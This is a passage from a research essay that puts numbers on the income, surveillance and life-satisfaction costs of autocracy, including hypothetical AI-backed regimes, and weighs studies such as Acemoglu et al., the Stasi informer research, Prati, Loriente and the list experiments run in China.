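*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known estimate of democracy's effect on income, which is that it raises GDP per person by about 20% over 25 years. The paper covers 175 countries between 1960 and 2010. It classes a country as a democracy only when several established indices agree, which gives 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. It includes democracies that soon failed, such as Argentina's between 1973 and 1976, because counting only lasting ones would mean choosing cases by how they turned out.

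A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because dictatorships tend to fall when the economy is doing badly. Income then starts from a low point, and some of the later recovery would have happened anyway. The team dealt with this by including each country's recent income in the equation:

y(t) = β × D(t) + γ₁ × y(t−1) + … + γ₄ × y(t−4) + country effect + year effect + error

Here y is the natural logarithm of GDP per person, and D is 1 in a democracy and 0 otherwise. The country effect accounts for permanent differences between countries, such as geography, and the year effect accounts for worldwide booms and slumps. The four γ terms measure how much this year's income depends on income in each of the previous four years. The coefficient β is the immediate effect of being a democracy, about 0.0079, or 0.8% of GDP per person.

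The effect builds up over time because income is persistent. The four γ terms sum to 0.963, so the long-run effect is β/(1 − 0.963), or about 0.21 log units. After 25 years the estimate is 0.169 log units (18%), with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.07 to 0.27 log units. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not noticeably richer after five or six years.

This approach assumes that countries about to democratise were not already heading for faster growth than others with similar recent incomes. Democracy spreads in regional waves, so a country is more likely to democratise when neighbours with a similar political history do, whatever its own economic prospects. The team used this pattern to check the result and got an estimate of about 25%. That estimate could still be wrong if something else that affects growth spreads through a region along with democracy, though the team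 tried to separate out regional economic shocks.

Many earlier studies found less benefit from democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues quote a 2005 review's conclusion that the net effect over five decades was "negative or null", and cite three other papers that found no significant effect. They argue that such studies often failed to account for the slump before democratisation. This is a good explanation for some of the disagreement, but the result still depends on the method, and even their own main estimates of the 25-year effect range from 0.085 to 0.295 log units. Later work by Markus Eberhardt, which held trade and investment constant, found an average gain of about 12%, with income falling by around 6.5% in the bottom quarter of countries. Holding investment constant may remove part of democracy's benefit, because democracy could raise income partly by increasing investment. Bollyky and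 colleagues found no correlation between increases in democratic experience and growth in GDP per person from 1995 to 2015, although a simple correlation does not account for the slump either.

Another objection, for which there is only limited evidence, is that some of the gain may be a reward from abroad. Rich democracies might give a new democracy aid, loans, trade deals or military protection that they would refuse a dictator. This matters for a global estimate because aid diverted from one country to another adds nothing to the world's income. Desbordes, Eberhardt and Larch (2025), in *A Democratic Dividend in Trade?*, studied the exports of 84 countries that changed regime at least once between 1950 and 2014. Exports were 46% higher after 30 years of democracy, but most of the effect disappeared once the team allowed for higher incomes. Democracies seem to have traded more because they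 had grown richer. Bollyky and colleagues report that most studies find no correlation between how much aid a country receives and how democratic it is. Loans and protection could still explain part of the 20%.

A gain of 20% is ln(1.2), or 0.18 log units, which is about a quarter of a doubling. Few people would lose that much at once. If the gap grows steadily for 25 years and then stays constant, the average over 40 years is about 0.125 log units. The table converts both figures to DALYs per person-year at the exchange rates given earlier.

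| Exchange rate | Full 20% gap | Average over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Coefficient Giving | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| HM Treasury, income coefficient of 1.96 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Same, with an income coefficient of 0.35 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

At any of the first three rates, lost income outweighs the 0.027 DALYs from early deaths. The choice of rate changes the result more than tenfold, so it matters more than whether the true gain is 12% or 20%. Adding the two losses double counts little, because only about a tenth of the fall in cardiovascular deaths that Bollyky and colleagues link to democracy came through higher GDP.

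The 20% is also an average for fairly ordinary democracies. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that democratisation, as they define it, would bring North Korea's institutions closer to those of countries such as Indonesia or Bangladesh in 2010, rather than turn it into South Korea. They find a larger effect where more people have secondary schooling, so citizens of rich democracies might have more to lose.

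### What Stasi informers cost

Surveillance may make people poorer, separately from any effect of lacking elections. East Germany is the best place to study this because many of the Stasi's records of its informers survive. In the 1980s the Stasi had about 142,000 informers, or 0.84% of the population. They were ordinary people who secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

The Stasi may have recruited more informers where it expected trouble, so comparing heavily watched places with lightly watched ones isn't enough to isolate the effect of surveillance. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) instead compares neighbouring East German counties on either side of a district border. The central government made nearly all policy, but the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to watch their areas, so these counties could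 be much alike and still have different numbers of informers.

The researchers compared pairs of such counties. To remove purely local reasons for recruiting informers, they also predicted each county's share of informers from the average in the rest of its district, and used only the predicted differences. They then assigned people in a long-running household survey to the county where they had lived in 1989, and tracked them after reunification even if they moved. As a check, they found that Stasi surveillance was unrelated to differences within the pairs in voting, unemployment or self-employment in the 1920s and 1930s, as it should be if the method works.

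The average county had 3.8 informers per 1,000 people. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 1.4 more informers per 1,000, lowered trust in strangers by about a tenth of a standard deviation and the share of people intending to vote by 4.5 percentage points. It also cut monthly earnings by 0.056 log units, or €84, and raised the share of time spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Political interest was already lower just after reunification, while the effects on income and unemployment became clear only in the mid-1990s. That order fits the researchers' view that damaged trust led to worse economic outcomes, partly because people got less education. Controlling for political arrests barely changed the results, so the harm seems to have come from the surveillance itself.

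People from heavily watched places were less trusting only when the team compared neighbouring counties. A simple comparison across all counties would have given the wrong answer, because it showed them to be slightly more trusting than others. The study's main weakness is that it compared only 14 districts, although most results held up under tests designed for small numbers of groups.

A loss of 0.056 log units is worth between 0.016 and 0.035 DALYs a year at the first three exchange rates in the table. If the effect were proportional down to zero informers, average surveillance would have caused a loss of about 0.15 log units, nearly as much as the whole 20% gain from democratisation. But every county in the data had some informers, so nobody knows whether the effect stays proportional down to zero. Adding the surveillance loss to the 20% would double-count it, because the 20% already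 includes any effect of surveillance on a country's output.

AI surveillance might damage trust less than the Stasi did. The Stasi relied on informers its targets knew, and Lichter and colleagues' estimates include the effect of that betrayal. Someone monitored through their phone has less reason to suspect their friends. But an AI system can monitor everyone, while the Stasi had to choose its targets, and people who can't speak freely anywhere may never find out whom they can trust. The earnings result is even harder to apply to permanent AI-backed rule, because Lichter and colleagues measured it in a market economy after the regime had fallen. It shows how surveillance affects people who later have to find jobs and start businesses. Under permanent rule, there may be no period after the regime, and there may be no jobs.

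### If rulers no longer need workers

Past autocracies lost income when they governed badly, partly because their economies ran on human labour. Acemoglu and colleagues find signs that democracy raises income through more investment, better schooling and health care, economic reform and less unrest, though they are less sure of these channels than of the overall effect. Several of the channels depend on human workers. A government that neglects its schools gets less skilled workers, and one that provokes strikes loses production. If machines did almost all the work, a government could neglect schools and ignore strikes but lose little production. Bad economic policy could still do damage, for example if the ruler's friends kept rival firms out of the market, but the 20% figure would no longer be a good guide.

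No economy has worked this way yet, so any figure for scenario A is a guess. A loss of zero is defensible if the regime gives people as much as a free society with the same technology would. That condition is demanding, because GDP could be just as high under both while the ruler kept most of it. Suppose people in scenario A receive $100,000 a year each but would have received $200,000 under a government they could vote out (illustrative figures). They are rich by today's standards but have still lost a doubling of income, worth 0.43 DALYs a year at GiveWell's rate and 0.19 at HM Treasury's main rate. Under logarithmic utility, this loss is as bad as a fall from $1,000 to $500, which is hard to believe. An analyst who doubts it should use a formula in which doubling income matters less to the rich, as *The Green Book* does, which will shrink the loss in scenario A.

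Scenario B is closest to the historical evidence, at least while people still do most of the work. The average losses in the table are therefore reasonable inputs, though anyone who finds the smaller growth estimates more convincing would use a lower value. These inputs would need revising as automation advanced, because people's livelihoods would then depend less on wages and more on whom the state chose to support.

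In scenario C, the same independence from workers makes the loss larger. A ruler with automated farms would not need farmers to get a harvest, so they could let a region go hungry and lose nothing. If incomes fell by half, the loss would again be one doubling. If they fell by 90%, it would be 3.3 doublings, or 1.4 DALYs a year at GiveWell's rate, which is more than the loss from death. Poverty that deep kills people, so it is better to count the resulting deaths directly, apply the income loss only to survivors, and cap it well below one DALY a year.

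## Reading the evidence on life satisfaction

Surveys of life satisfaction provide the third term of L, felt wellbeing. If seven points of satisfaction for a year count as one healthy year, losing half a point for a year equals about 0.07 DALYs, more than twice the yearly loss from early deaths in scenario B. Losing a tenth of a point would hardly affect the total. Published studies reach different conclusions about whether autocracy lowers satisfaction at all, but their results conflict less than those conclusions suggest.

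### Why comparing countries misleads

People in democracies report more satisfying lives. Bromo, Pacek and Radcliff (2024), in *Varieties of democracy and life satisfaction*, compared 103 countries using five indices that each score a different aspect of democracy from 0 to 1. After adjusting for national income, unemployment, welfare spending, the age of the population and the quality of government, they found that moving from 0 to 1 was associated with 0.4 to 1.0 more points of satisfaction, though few countries differ by that much. On the broadest index, which has a coefficient of 0.62, a hypothetical country that fell from 0.8 to 0.2 would lose about 0.37 points.

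Without those adjustments the gap would be much wider, because rich countries tend to be democratic. In the same data, satisfaction rises by about 0.67 points for each unit of log income. If democracies were three times as rich as autocracies (again illustrative), income alone would produce a gap of ln(3) × 0.67, or about 0.7 points, even if the political system had no effect on satisfaction. Adjusting for income removes that part of the gap, but rich countries also tend to have healthier people and more reliable courts, and no list of controls covers every such difference. Some controls also remove part of democracy's own effect. Bromo and colleagues adjust for the quality of government, which they admit is broad enough to serve as a measure of democracy itself.

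Happiness may also help democracy survive. Inglehart and Ponarin (2013) argue in *Happiness and Democracy, 1972-2008* that an elected government needs its people's support because they can vote democracy out of existence, as they did in Weimar Germany, while a dictatorship can survive discontent by using force. Unhappy countries would then have trouble staying democratic even if democracy had no effect on happiness. In surveys of 42 countries between 1981 and 1990, the correlation between wellbeing and democracy was 0.81. Around 1990, dozens of countries became much more democratic, but their happiness rose slightly or not at all. With many unhappy countries now democratic, the correlation between happiness and democracy fell from about 0.7 to about 0.25 by 1995. For life satisfaction, it fell from between 0.7 and 0.8 to below 0.5, and later recovered to about 0.55.

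Russia is their main example. Its political freedoms grew rapidly in the late 1980s while happiness declined a little. By 2006 the country was authoritarian again, and happiness had risen. But over the same period Russian incomes fell by more than half and then recovered, and life expectancy dropped by several years, so economic changes could be masking a sizeable benefit from democracy. The end of dictatorship in Spain and Portugal disrupted personal happiness less than the collapse of communism did, according to Álvarez and Ramos-Palencia (2025), whose *Living to tell the tale* used older Europeans' memories of the happiest period of their lives.

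The events of 1990 are good evidence that democracy doesn't quickly make people happy, but weaker evidence against a slow effect. Inglehart and Ponarin themselves expect democracy to raise happiness in the long run by giving people more choice.

### Satisfaction before and after a change of regime

*Impact of Episodes of Regime Transformation on Subjective Well-Being* (Prati, 2024) follows 166 countries from 2005 to 2021 to account for permanent differences between them. The period included 22 shifts from democracy to autocracy and 18 in the opposite direction. The satisfaction data come from the Gallup World Poll, which asks people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Prati also used two measures of emotion, based on whether people had felt emotions such as enjoyment or worry the day before.

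The method is an event study, which estimates a separate effect for each year before and after the shift:

satisfaction = β(k) + g × log income + country effect + year effect + error

Here k is the number of years since the shift, and β is zero by definition in the year before it. So β(5) is the change in satisfaction from the year before the shift to the fifth year after it, minus the change in countries that had no shift, with income held constant.

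| Years after a shift to autocracy | Estimated change in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.01 | −0.22 to 0.24 |
| 1 | +0.02 | −0.26 to 0.30 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.33 to 0.24 |
| 3 | +0.01 | −0.37 to 0.38 |
| 4 | −0.16 | −0.59 to 0.27 |
| 5 | −0.03 | −0.51 to 0.45 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.78 to 0.34 |
| 7 | +0.19 | −0.28 to 0.66 |
| 8 | −0.17 | −0.78 to 0.44 |
| 9 | +0.21 | −0.23 to 0.65 |
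| 10 | +0.43 | −0.03 to 0.90 |

None of these estimates differs significantly from zero, and they show no consistent direction. Prati concludes that there is no basis for claiming that a shift towards democracy or autocracy changes wellbeing.

But the intervals are wide. Five years after a shift, the data are compatible with anything from a half-point loss to a gain of nearly half a point. A half-point loss also falls inside the intervals for years four, six and eight. The data consistently rule out a loss that large only in the first few years. Prati's study is therefore good evidence against a large, immediate drop in satisfaction, but poor evidence about slower changes.

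The study could miss an effect as large as that of unemployment. HM Treasury puts the drop in life satisfaction from losing a job, apart from the effect of lost wages, at 0.46 points. If a shift to autocracy left everyone's satisfaction that much lower five years later, a study with Prati's standard error of 0.24 would have only about an even chance of finding a significant effect.

The estimates for years nine and ten deserve little weight because they depend on fewer countries. Only shifts that happened by 2011 can have a tenth year in the data. The rise from −0.17 in year eight to +0.43 in year ten probably reflects which countries remain in the sample, rather than people coming to accept their new rulers.

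Prati did find three significant changes, all after shifts to democracy. Life ratings were 0.18 points higher in the third year, and positive emotion was slightly lower in the fifth and seventh. But the study produced 66 such estimates (two kinds of shift, three outcomes and 11 years), and about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone.

The method assumes that life satisfaction in countries with a shift would otherwise have followed the same path as in the rest. That looks reasonable for shifts to autocracy, since satisfaction showed no clear trend in the preceding years. It looks less so for shifts to democracy, because ratings rose by 0.33 points between three years and one year before the shift. Dating the shifts is also a problem, because governments often take years to dismantle democracy, and ratings from the year before the official shift may already reflect some of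 the damage.

Flavin's *Democracy and Life Satisfaction* uses the same poll but gets a more precise answer by estimating one average effect instead of one for each year. Using a yes-or-no measure of democracy and holding income and several other conditions constant, Flavin estimates the effect of being a democracy at −0.015 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.21 to 0.18. Taken at face value, this makes a loss of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But Flavin compares each year's satisfaction with the same year's political system, over only 16 years, so the estimate would mostly miss a benefit that took decades to build up. The interval is also much wider, from about −0.44 to 0.86, for a full move from 0 to 1 on a finer index of electoral democracy.

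Comparisons over longer periods are also inconclusive. The World Database of Happiness lists a study of 42 countries, each with surveys at least ten years apart, that found a small positive but statistically insignificant link between changes in democracy and changes in life satisfaction. However, the study controlled for how free people felt to choose, which is one of the main ways democracy could make them more satisfied. Bromo and Pacek report early results in *Democratic Backsliding and Subjective Well-Being* suggesting that satisfaction is lower where democracy is in decline.

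### Fitting each country separately

A cruder approach is to regress satisfaction on income and a democracy index separately for each country, then average the results. Across 160 countries with about ten observations each, the average effect of a full move from no democracy to complete democracy is a drop of 1.9 points, and the relationship is positive in 45% of countries. In the European Union, the average is a gain of about 1.5 points. These are huge effects with opposite signs, and neither should carry much weight.

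Ten observations are very few for a regression that estimates an intercept and two slopes, and most countries' democracy scores barely change in a decade. If a country's score rises by 0.01 while satisfaction happens to fall by 0.1 points, the implied effect of full democracy is a loss of ten points, the entire length of the scale. A simple average gives that country as much weight as one that had a revolution. In one version of this exercise, which used a civil-liberties index and the share of people who are satisfied, the average effect was about minus 2 trillion.

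Time trends are another problem. If democracy scores drift down over a decade while satisfaction drifts up, a regression will link the two even if they are unrelated. Flavin's method guards against this by removing changes common to all countries in a given year, and it gives more influence to countries whose political systems changed. The separate regressions are useful mainly for showing that experience varies a great deal between countries.

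### What holding income constant removes

Comparing people at the same income leaves out any dissatisfaction that autocracy causes by making them poorer, which the master formula already counts as lost income. The amount left out is modest. In Flavin's results, satisfaction rises by just under 0.6 points for each unit of log income, so the full 20% income gap from the evidence on growth (0.18 log units) would account for about 0.11 points, or 0.07 points on average over 40 years. In the first five years after a shift, the amount is probably close to zero, since the growth effect takes longer to appear. Holding income constant therefore can't explain why Prati found so small an effect.

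Comparing life satisfaction in equally rich countries can introduce a bias of its own. Two countries might start out equally rich before one becomes an autocracy. If autocracy usually slows growth but the two are still equally rich ten years later, the autocracy has probably had some good luck, such as an oil boom. If the boom also paid for popular handouts, it would have raised satisfaction by more than the rise in income alone would, and the comparison would understate the harm from autocracy.

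Some studies control for things that belong in the estimate. One of Flavin's two sets of controls includes satisfaction with one's freedom to choose what to do in life. With that control, a regime that took away this freedom would show a loss only if it also harmed people in some other way. The result quoted above comes from the other set, which does not have this problem.

### Comparing people by years lived under democracy

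In *Democracy Does Cause Happiness*, Loriente (2025) looked for slow effects by counting how many years each person had lived under democracy since the age of six. The data cover about 418,000 people in 103 countries, surveyed between 1981 and 2022.

Spain and Britain show how the comparison works. A British person aged 60 in 2000 had lived under democracy for 54 years since turning six, but a Spanish person of the same age had done so for only about 23, if Spanish democracy began in 1977. A 25-year-old in either country would have had 19 years. If older people are less satisfied relative to younger people in Spain than in Britain, the method attributes the difference to the 31 years of democracy that the older Spaniard missed. A lasting national difference, such as a habit of giving cheerful answers, cancels out because it affects both age groups.

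Loriente reports effects in standard deviations. The table gives the results for the yes-or-no measure of democracy and converts them into ordinary units using each variable's standard deviation in the sample.

| Outcome | Effect of one standard deviation more years, in standard deviations | Effect of 40 more years under democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, 1 to 10 | 0.148 | +0.76 points |
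| Reports good health | 0.149 | +15 percentage points |
| Sense of control over life, 1 to 10 | 0.044 | +0.22 points |

The standard deviation is 18.3 years for time lived under democracy and 2.35 points for life satisfaction. With a standardized coefficient of 0.148, each year under democracy corresponds to 0.148 × 2.35 / 18.3 = 0.019 points of satisfaction (95% interval 0.014 to 0.024). A measure that scores democracy by degree gives 0.030 points for each year of complete democracy. For a realistic difference of 0.6 on that index, this is 0.018 points per year, nearly the same as the first estimate.

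These results conflict with Prati's less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. At 0.019 points a year, five years under autocracy instead of democracy would lower satisfaction by about 0.1 points, well inside Prati's interval of −0.51 to 0.45. To have a good chance of detecting a loss that small, Prati would have needed data on roughly 50 times as many shifts to autocracy, more than a thousand in total. Both papers could be right, with Prati's describing the first few years after a shift and the other describing the effect of a lifetime.

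The effect does not seem to fade. Loriente found that living under democracy between the ages of 18 and 25 had a particularly consistent link with later wellbeing, and that the link with satisfaction was, if anything, stronger at older ages. People who spent all eight of those years under democracy report about 0.36 points more satisfaction than people who spent them under autocracy. This is some evidence that people don't simply get used to a lack of freedom, though it comes from people whose countries mostly became free later.

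The weak point is that many older people in former autocracies also lived through war or hunger, or lost their savings and jobs when communism collapsed. If these experiences left them less satisfied, Loriente's method would wrongly attribute the effect to their missing years of democracy. Loriente found that democracy in the decade before a person's birth did not predict their wellbeing, but this check can't detect shocks that hit people as adults. Loriente also used democracy in neighbouring countries to predict exposure and got similar results, but the neighbours of post-communist countries were often post-communist too and went through the same crisis. The link with satisfaction also held when Loriente left out Europe altogether, which is more reassuring.

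Democracy's effect on people's sense of control is also surprisingly weak. It is the smallest of the effects, and with the graded measure of democracy it isn't statistically significant over a lifetime. If democracy raised satisfaction mainly by making people freer, this effect should be strong. The effect on health is much larger, so better health may account for a good part of the gain in satisfaction.

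*The impact of varieties of democracy on subjective well-being* (2026) uses data on 144 countries from 2005 to 2020. It finds that democracy, measured by any of its five indices, raises life satisfaction by giving people more freedom to make life choices. Only liberal democracy, measured by one of those indices, also reduces negative emotions.

This study covers nearly the same years as Prati's but reaches a different conclusion, largely because of its method. To separate cause from effect, researchers usually look for an outside event that changed democracy without directly affecting happiness. This study instead constructs a substitute from the data, using a technique devised by the economist Arthur Lewbel. The technique relies on democracy being harder to predict in some kinds of country than in others, and it works only if any hidden causes of both democracy and happiness are equally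 strong in all of them. That is hard to check, and it could easily be false if, say, trust between citizens matters more in poor countries. The study adds some support for a positive effect, but less than a natural experiment would.

### Whether people believe they live in a democracy

Life satisfaction may depend more on how democratic people think their country is than on how experts rate it. *The Impact of Democracy on People's Well-Being through Enhanced Autonomy* (Waterschoot and Ryan, 2026) followed 57 countries through two or three survey rounds between 2005 and 2022. When a country's expert-rated democracy score rose, its people tended to see it as more democratic, but the score had no significant direct correlation with their wellbeing. Changes in perceived democracy were significantly correlated with wellbeing, and increases were linked with feeling more choice and control in life.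 That feeling accounted for about a quarter of the link between perceived democracy and life satisfaction.

This doesn't prove that believing in one's democracy makes a person happier. People who are pleased with life for other reasons may rate their government more highly, and both answers come from the same survey. If the belief does matter, a regime could avoid much of the fall in satisfaction by persuading people that they still have a say. In scenario A, elections continue but change nothing, and an AI system that controlled the news could make them look competitive. People might then feel almost no loss, even though they had lost all power over their government.

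The effect of democracy on life satisfaction may also depend on people's values. *Effect of emancipative values on life satisfaction across different levels of democracy* found no significant average effect of liberal democracy, but the effect was more positive among people who highly value free choice and equality. The average could therefore understate the loss to people who care most about their freedom, many of whom presumably live in democracies now. Children who grew up under the regime might care less about freedom and so report a smaller loss.

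### A range for the yearly loss

For scenario B, a reasonable central estimate is a loss of 0.2 life-satisfaction points a year, with a range from 0 to 0.5. That is about 0.03 DALYs (range 0 to 0.07), close to the 0.027 DALYs from early deaths.

The central value starts from Loriente's estimate of 0.019 points per year. At that rate, a person who spent the next 40 years under autocracy instead of democracy would end up 0.76 points less satisfied. The gap would grow steadily from zero, so it would average 0.38 points, or 0.42 after converting Loriente's 1 to 10 scale to 0 to 10. Subtracting the 0.07 points that come from lower income leaves 0.35. Cutting this to 0.2 seems sensible, because the disruption after communism may have inflated it and the estimates from before-and-after studies centre on zero. The size of the cut is a matter of judgement, and someone who trusted Flavin's estimate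 more would choose 0.1 or less.

The top of the range is close to 0.46 points, the average upper end of Loriente's interval once income is removed, and Prati's results for years four, five, six and eight don't exclude it. The bottom is zero because no study finds that autocracy reliably makes people more satisfied. But the intervals allow a small gain, so an analyst who draws random values from the range should let some fall slightly below zero to keep the average from being too high.

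Part of the 0.2 points may come from worse health. This isn't double counting as long as the health term covers mainly early deaths, because the effect of living with a chronic illness is then counted nowhere else. An analyst who adds a separate figure for non-fatal illness should lower the felt loss accordingly.

A gradual build-up also changes how the loss depends on time. If satisfaction falls by 0.019 points for each year under autocracy, the average loss over a regime's first decade is about 0.1 points. But a person never regains the missed years of democracy, so ten years under autocracy would leave them about 0.19 points less satisfied for the rest of their life. Multiplying a constant yearly loss by T would then overstate the harm during a short regime and miss the harm afterwards. For rule that lasts most of a lifetime, a constant loss of 0.2 points is good enough.

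The other scenarios lie further from the evidence, and the figures for them below are guesses.

| Scenario | Points lost per year | Central value in DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| A, abundance without power | 0 to 0.3, centred on 0.1 | 0.014 |
| B, today's closed autocracies | 0 to 0.5, centred on 0.2 | 0.029 |
| C, mass terror | 1 to 4, centred on 2 | 0.29 |

In scenario A, good government could outweigh the felt loss of freedom. Flavin found that a one-standard-deviation improvement in government effectiveness, which includes the quality of public services, was associated with a gain of 0.33 points in life satisfaction. An AI-run civil service might improve effectiveness by much more than one standard deviation. As with economic growth, though, this counts in the regime's favour only if a free society with the same technology would have had worse services.

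The lowest national average in Bromo and colleagues' data, 3.87, gives some sense of scale for scenario C. It is about 1.7 points below the average for all 103 countries. A country under mass terror would presumably have an even lower average, although part of the 1.7-point gap reflects poverty, which has its own term.

Past changes of regime differ from AI-backed rule in ways that could make the felt loss larger or smaller. Many of the countries in Prati's study probably kept some form of multiparty elections, so their people lost less than people would under scenario B. They also had reason to hope: *Democratic backsliding*, an encyclopaedia article, reports that more than half of all declines into autocracy between 1900 and 2023 soon led to renewed democratisation. If people knew that their regime would never fall, they might despair, and 0.2 would then be too low. They might instead stop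 thinking about politics and turn to things they could still control, which could reduce the felt loss.

Permanent rule could even raise reported life satisfaction. Gallup asks people to rate their lives on a ladder whose top step is the best life possible for them. Under a worldwide regime, people would have no free country to compare with their own, and younger people would not remember one. If they could no longer imagine a freer life as possible, they would lower their standard for the best possible life, and could place themselves on a higher step even though their lives had not improved. Fear of answering truthfully would also distort the results.

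## Checking what wellbeing answers miss under surveillance

The central estimate for scenario B, a loss of 0.2 life-satisfaction points a year, is based on what people told interviewers. A real loss could be missing from their answers for four reasons. People may be afraid to report it, their feelings may have recovered, they may have changed what they mean by a 6 out of 10, or the regime may have convinced them that they are still free.

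Only some of these would make the estimate wrong. Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024), in *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, treat a reported score as a person's true happiness plus a reporting bias. For a change of regime, this gives:

Reported loss = felt loss − increase in reporting bias

Bias in survey answers cancels out if it is the same before and after the change. Fear and shifts in how people use the rating scale increase the bias, so they hide a loss that people feel. Recovery and persuasion reduce the loss people feel, so the survey is accurate in those cases. Anything else the person has lost belongs in the agency term of the formula.

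### Fear of answering honestly

A list experiment lets people admit to a view without revealing it individually. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. One group reads three harmless statements, and the other reads the same three plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. Since the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.2 (illustrative figures), about 70% agree with it, but nobody can tell whether a particular person who answered "2" is one of them.

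In China, this method has uncovered much hidden opposition. Two online surveys in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people each, asked about support for the government both directly and through lists.

| Statement | Agreed when asked directly | Agreed in the list experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | About 95% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 90–94% | About 65% |
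| China's system of government is best | 85–89% | Just over 50% |

When asked directly, only 8% of those unwilling to protest said fear was the reason. In the list experiment, the estimated share of all respondents held back by fear was nearly 40%. Even that may be too low, because people who suspect the state is monitoring the survey may not trust a list either.

*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* also found systematic bias in all four of its list experiments in China, but other researchers have found much less. Their estimates of how much Chinese respondents overstate their trust in the government range from almost nothing to 14 percentage points. Across 21 studies of autocracies, people overstated their support for the regime by an average of 14 points. In Russia, estimates of how much people overstate their support for Vladimir Putin range from about 7 to 20 points.

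In a list experiment, a person who agrees with all four statements reveals that they agree with the sensitive one, so researchers have to choose a set of harmless statements that few people would accept in full. List questions are also longer and more confusing than direct ones, and careless answers can look like concealment. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) notes that direct questions may work better in some settings.

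Tannenberg (2017), in *The autocratic trust bias*, looked for fear in the Afrobarometer surveys of African countries. Interviewers introduce themselves as independent, but they end by asking respondents who they think sent them, and 53% named the government. In Guinea, 56% of those who named the government said they trusted the president "a lot", compared with 31% of those who believed the survey was independent. In much more democratic Ghana, the gap was only 4 points. The same pattern appeared across 36 countries and more than 140,000 respondents, although a few repressive countries did not fit it. In Sudan, for example, people who named the government reported less trust in the president.

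This comparison can't measure all concealment, because people may be cautious even when they believe the interviewer. People who suspect the government may also differ from the rest in ways that the study's controls for age, education and poverty miss. A separate comparison in eight African countries found no systematic difference between answers given to independent interviewers and those given to national statistics offices. Fear clearly distorts political answers in some autocracies, but the size of the distortion varies too much to apply one country's figure to another.

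### Whether fear affects life satisfaction

For a WELLBY estimate, it matters whether people who hide their opinion of the president also hide their unhappiness. Studies that include a non-political question suggest that they mostly don't. Tannenberg found that suspecting the government made no difference to how much people said they trusted their neighbours or relatives in the two later survey rounds that asked. An earlier round, with only 17 countries, did show a bias. Tannenberg (2022), in *The autocratic bias*, again found that regime type did not systematically affect answers to apolitical questions, this time with 228,000 respondents in 37 countries.

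An experiment in Kazakhstan supports the same conclusion. In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) reminded randomly chosen participants that the government could access information about their online activity. The reminder raised the share who refused to answer questions about protest, sanctions and the war in Ukraine by 3.3 percentage points, from about 30%. It had no effect on a question about whether working more than 50 hours a week is justified. Assuring people that encryption protected their answers did not make them more open.

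The Kazakh result is a minimum estimate of political fear. Everyone in the survey already lived under surveillance, so the experiment measured only the effect of being reminded of it. Karpa also counted refusals, which miss frightened people who give the approved answer instead.

None of these studies included life satisfaction among their non-political questions. A question about it seems closer to one about trust in neighbours than to one about trust in the president, since people can be unhappy without blaming the government. That could change under a regime that presented happiness as proof of its success, or that used AI to search ordinary conversation for signs of discontent. In scenario C, where a neighbour's report can get someone killed, no survey answer deserves much trust.

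Researchers could test this directly with a list experiment whose sensitive statement was "I am dissatisfied with my life". It would need to be large enough to detect even a little concealment. If 5% of people hid their dissatisfaction by scoring themselves three points too high, the national average would be 0.15 points too high, which is most of the estimated loss in scenario B. Detecting concealment at that rate with reasonable confidence would take about 10,000 respondents, assuming a standard deviation of 0.9 in the number of statements people agree with.

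People who have left the country offer another test. Andreoni and colleagues asked people how happy they would feel, on a 1 to 7 scale, after an event such as a break-up or a promotion, and how happy they would say they were if a survey asked. For most of the events, people who had recently been through them answered the same two questions about the past. Emigrants could answer both questions about life under the regime without having to fear its police. They were probably unhappier there than the people who stayed, but the test uses only the difference between each emigrant's two answers.

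### Feelings that recover

Adaptation means that people's feelings return towards their old level after a change for better or worse. Someone who loses the right to criticise the government may be miserable for a year, then become absorbed in work, children or football and honestly give a higher wellbeing score.

Adaptation matters most when an analyst multiplies one year's loss over several decades. Suppose, for illustration, that a new regime lowers satisfaction by 0.5 points and the loss then halves every five years. The average loss over 40 years is only 0.09 points, so multiplying the first year's loss by 40 would overstate the total more than fivefold.

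The best test of adaptation is to interview the same people before the change and for many years after it. Neither Prati nor Loriente had such data, but their results give some indication of how fully people adapt. If people suffered a sharp loss and then adapted, Prati's estimates would fall in the first few years after a shift to autocracy and rise again later. The estimates show no such fall, so adaptation after the shift is unlikely to be hiding a large early loss. It could still hide losses where rulers dismantled democracy slowly, because people would have been adapting all along.

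The lasting differences that Loriente and Marheinecke and colleagues found suggest that people do not adapt fully. But most of the people they studied had seen their country become free, which may have kept them from adapting fully by reminding them of what they had missed.

Another kind of evidence for adaptation is weaker than it looks. People tend to predict stronger feelings after an event than people who have lived through it report, and psychologists often attribute this gap to people underestimating how well they will adapt. Andreoni and colleagues found that a substantial part of the gap came from misreporting after the event. People do still seem to misjudge their future feelings, but by less than a simple comparison of predictions and reports implies.

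### Changes in how people use the scale

A person can also give a higher score without feeling better, for instance because they have lowered their idea of the best possible life. This looks the same as adaptation from the score alone, but it is a measurement error that an analyst should correct.

The standard test uses anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whose lives respondents rate on the same scale as their own. The descriptions stay fixed, so a change in their ratings shows that people are using the scale differently. Suppose average satisfaction rises from 6.0 to 6.1 after a takeover, while the average rating of the imaginary lives rises from 5.0 to 5.4 (illustrative figures). People now rate the same lives 0.4 points higher, so their own lives have got worse by 0.3 points. This adjustment works only if people judge themselves by the standard they apply to others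 and understand the descriptions in the same way as before.

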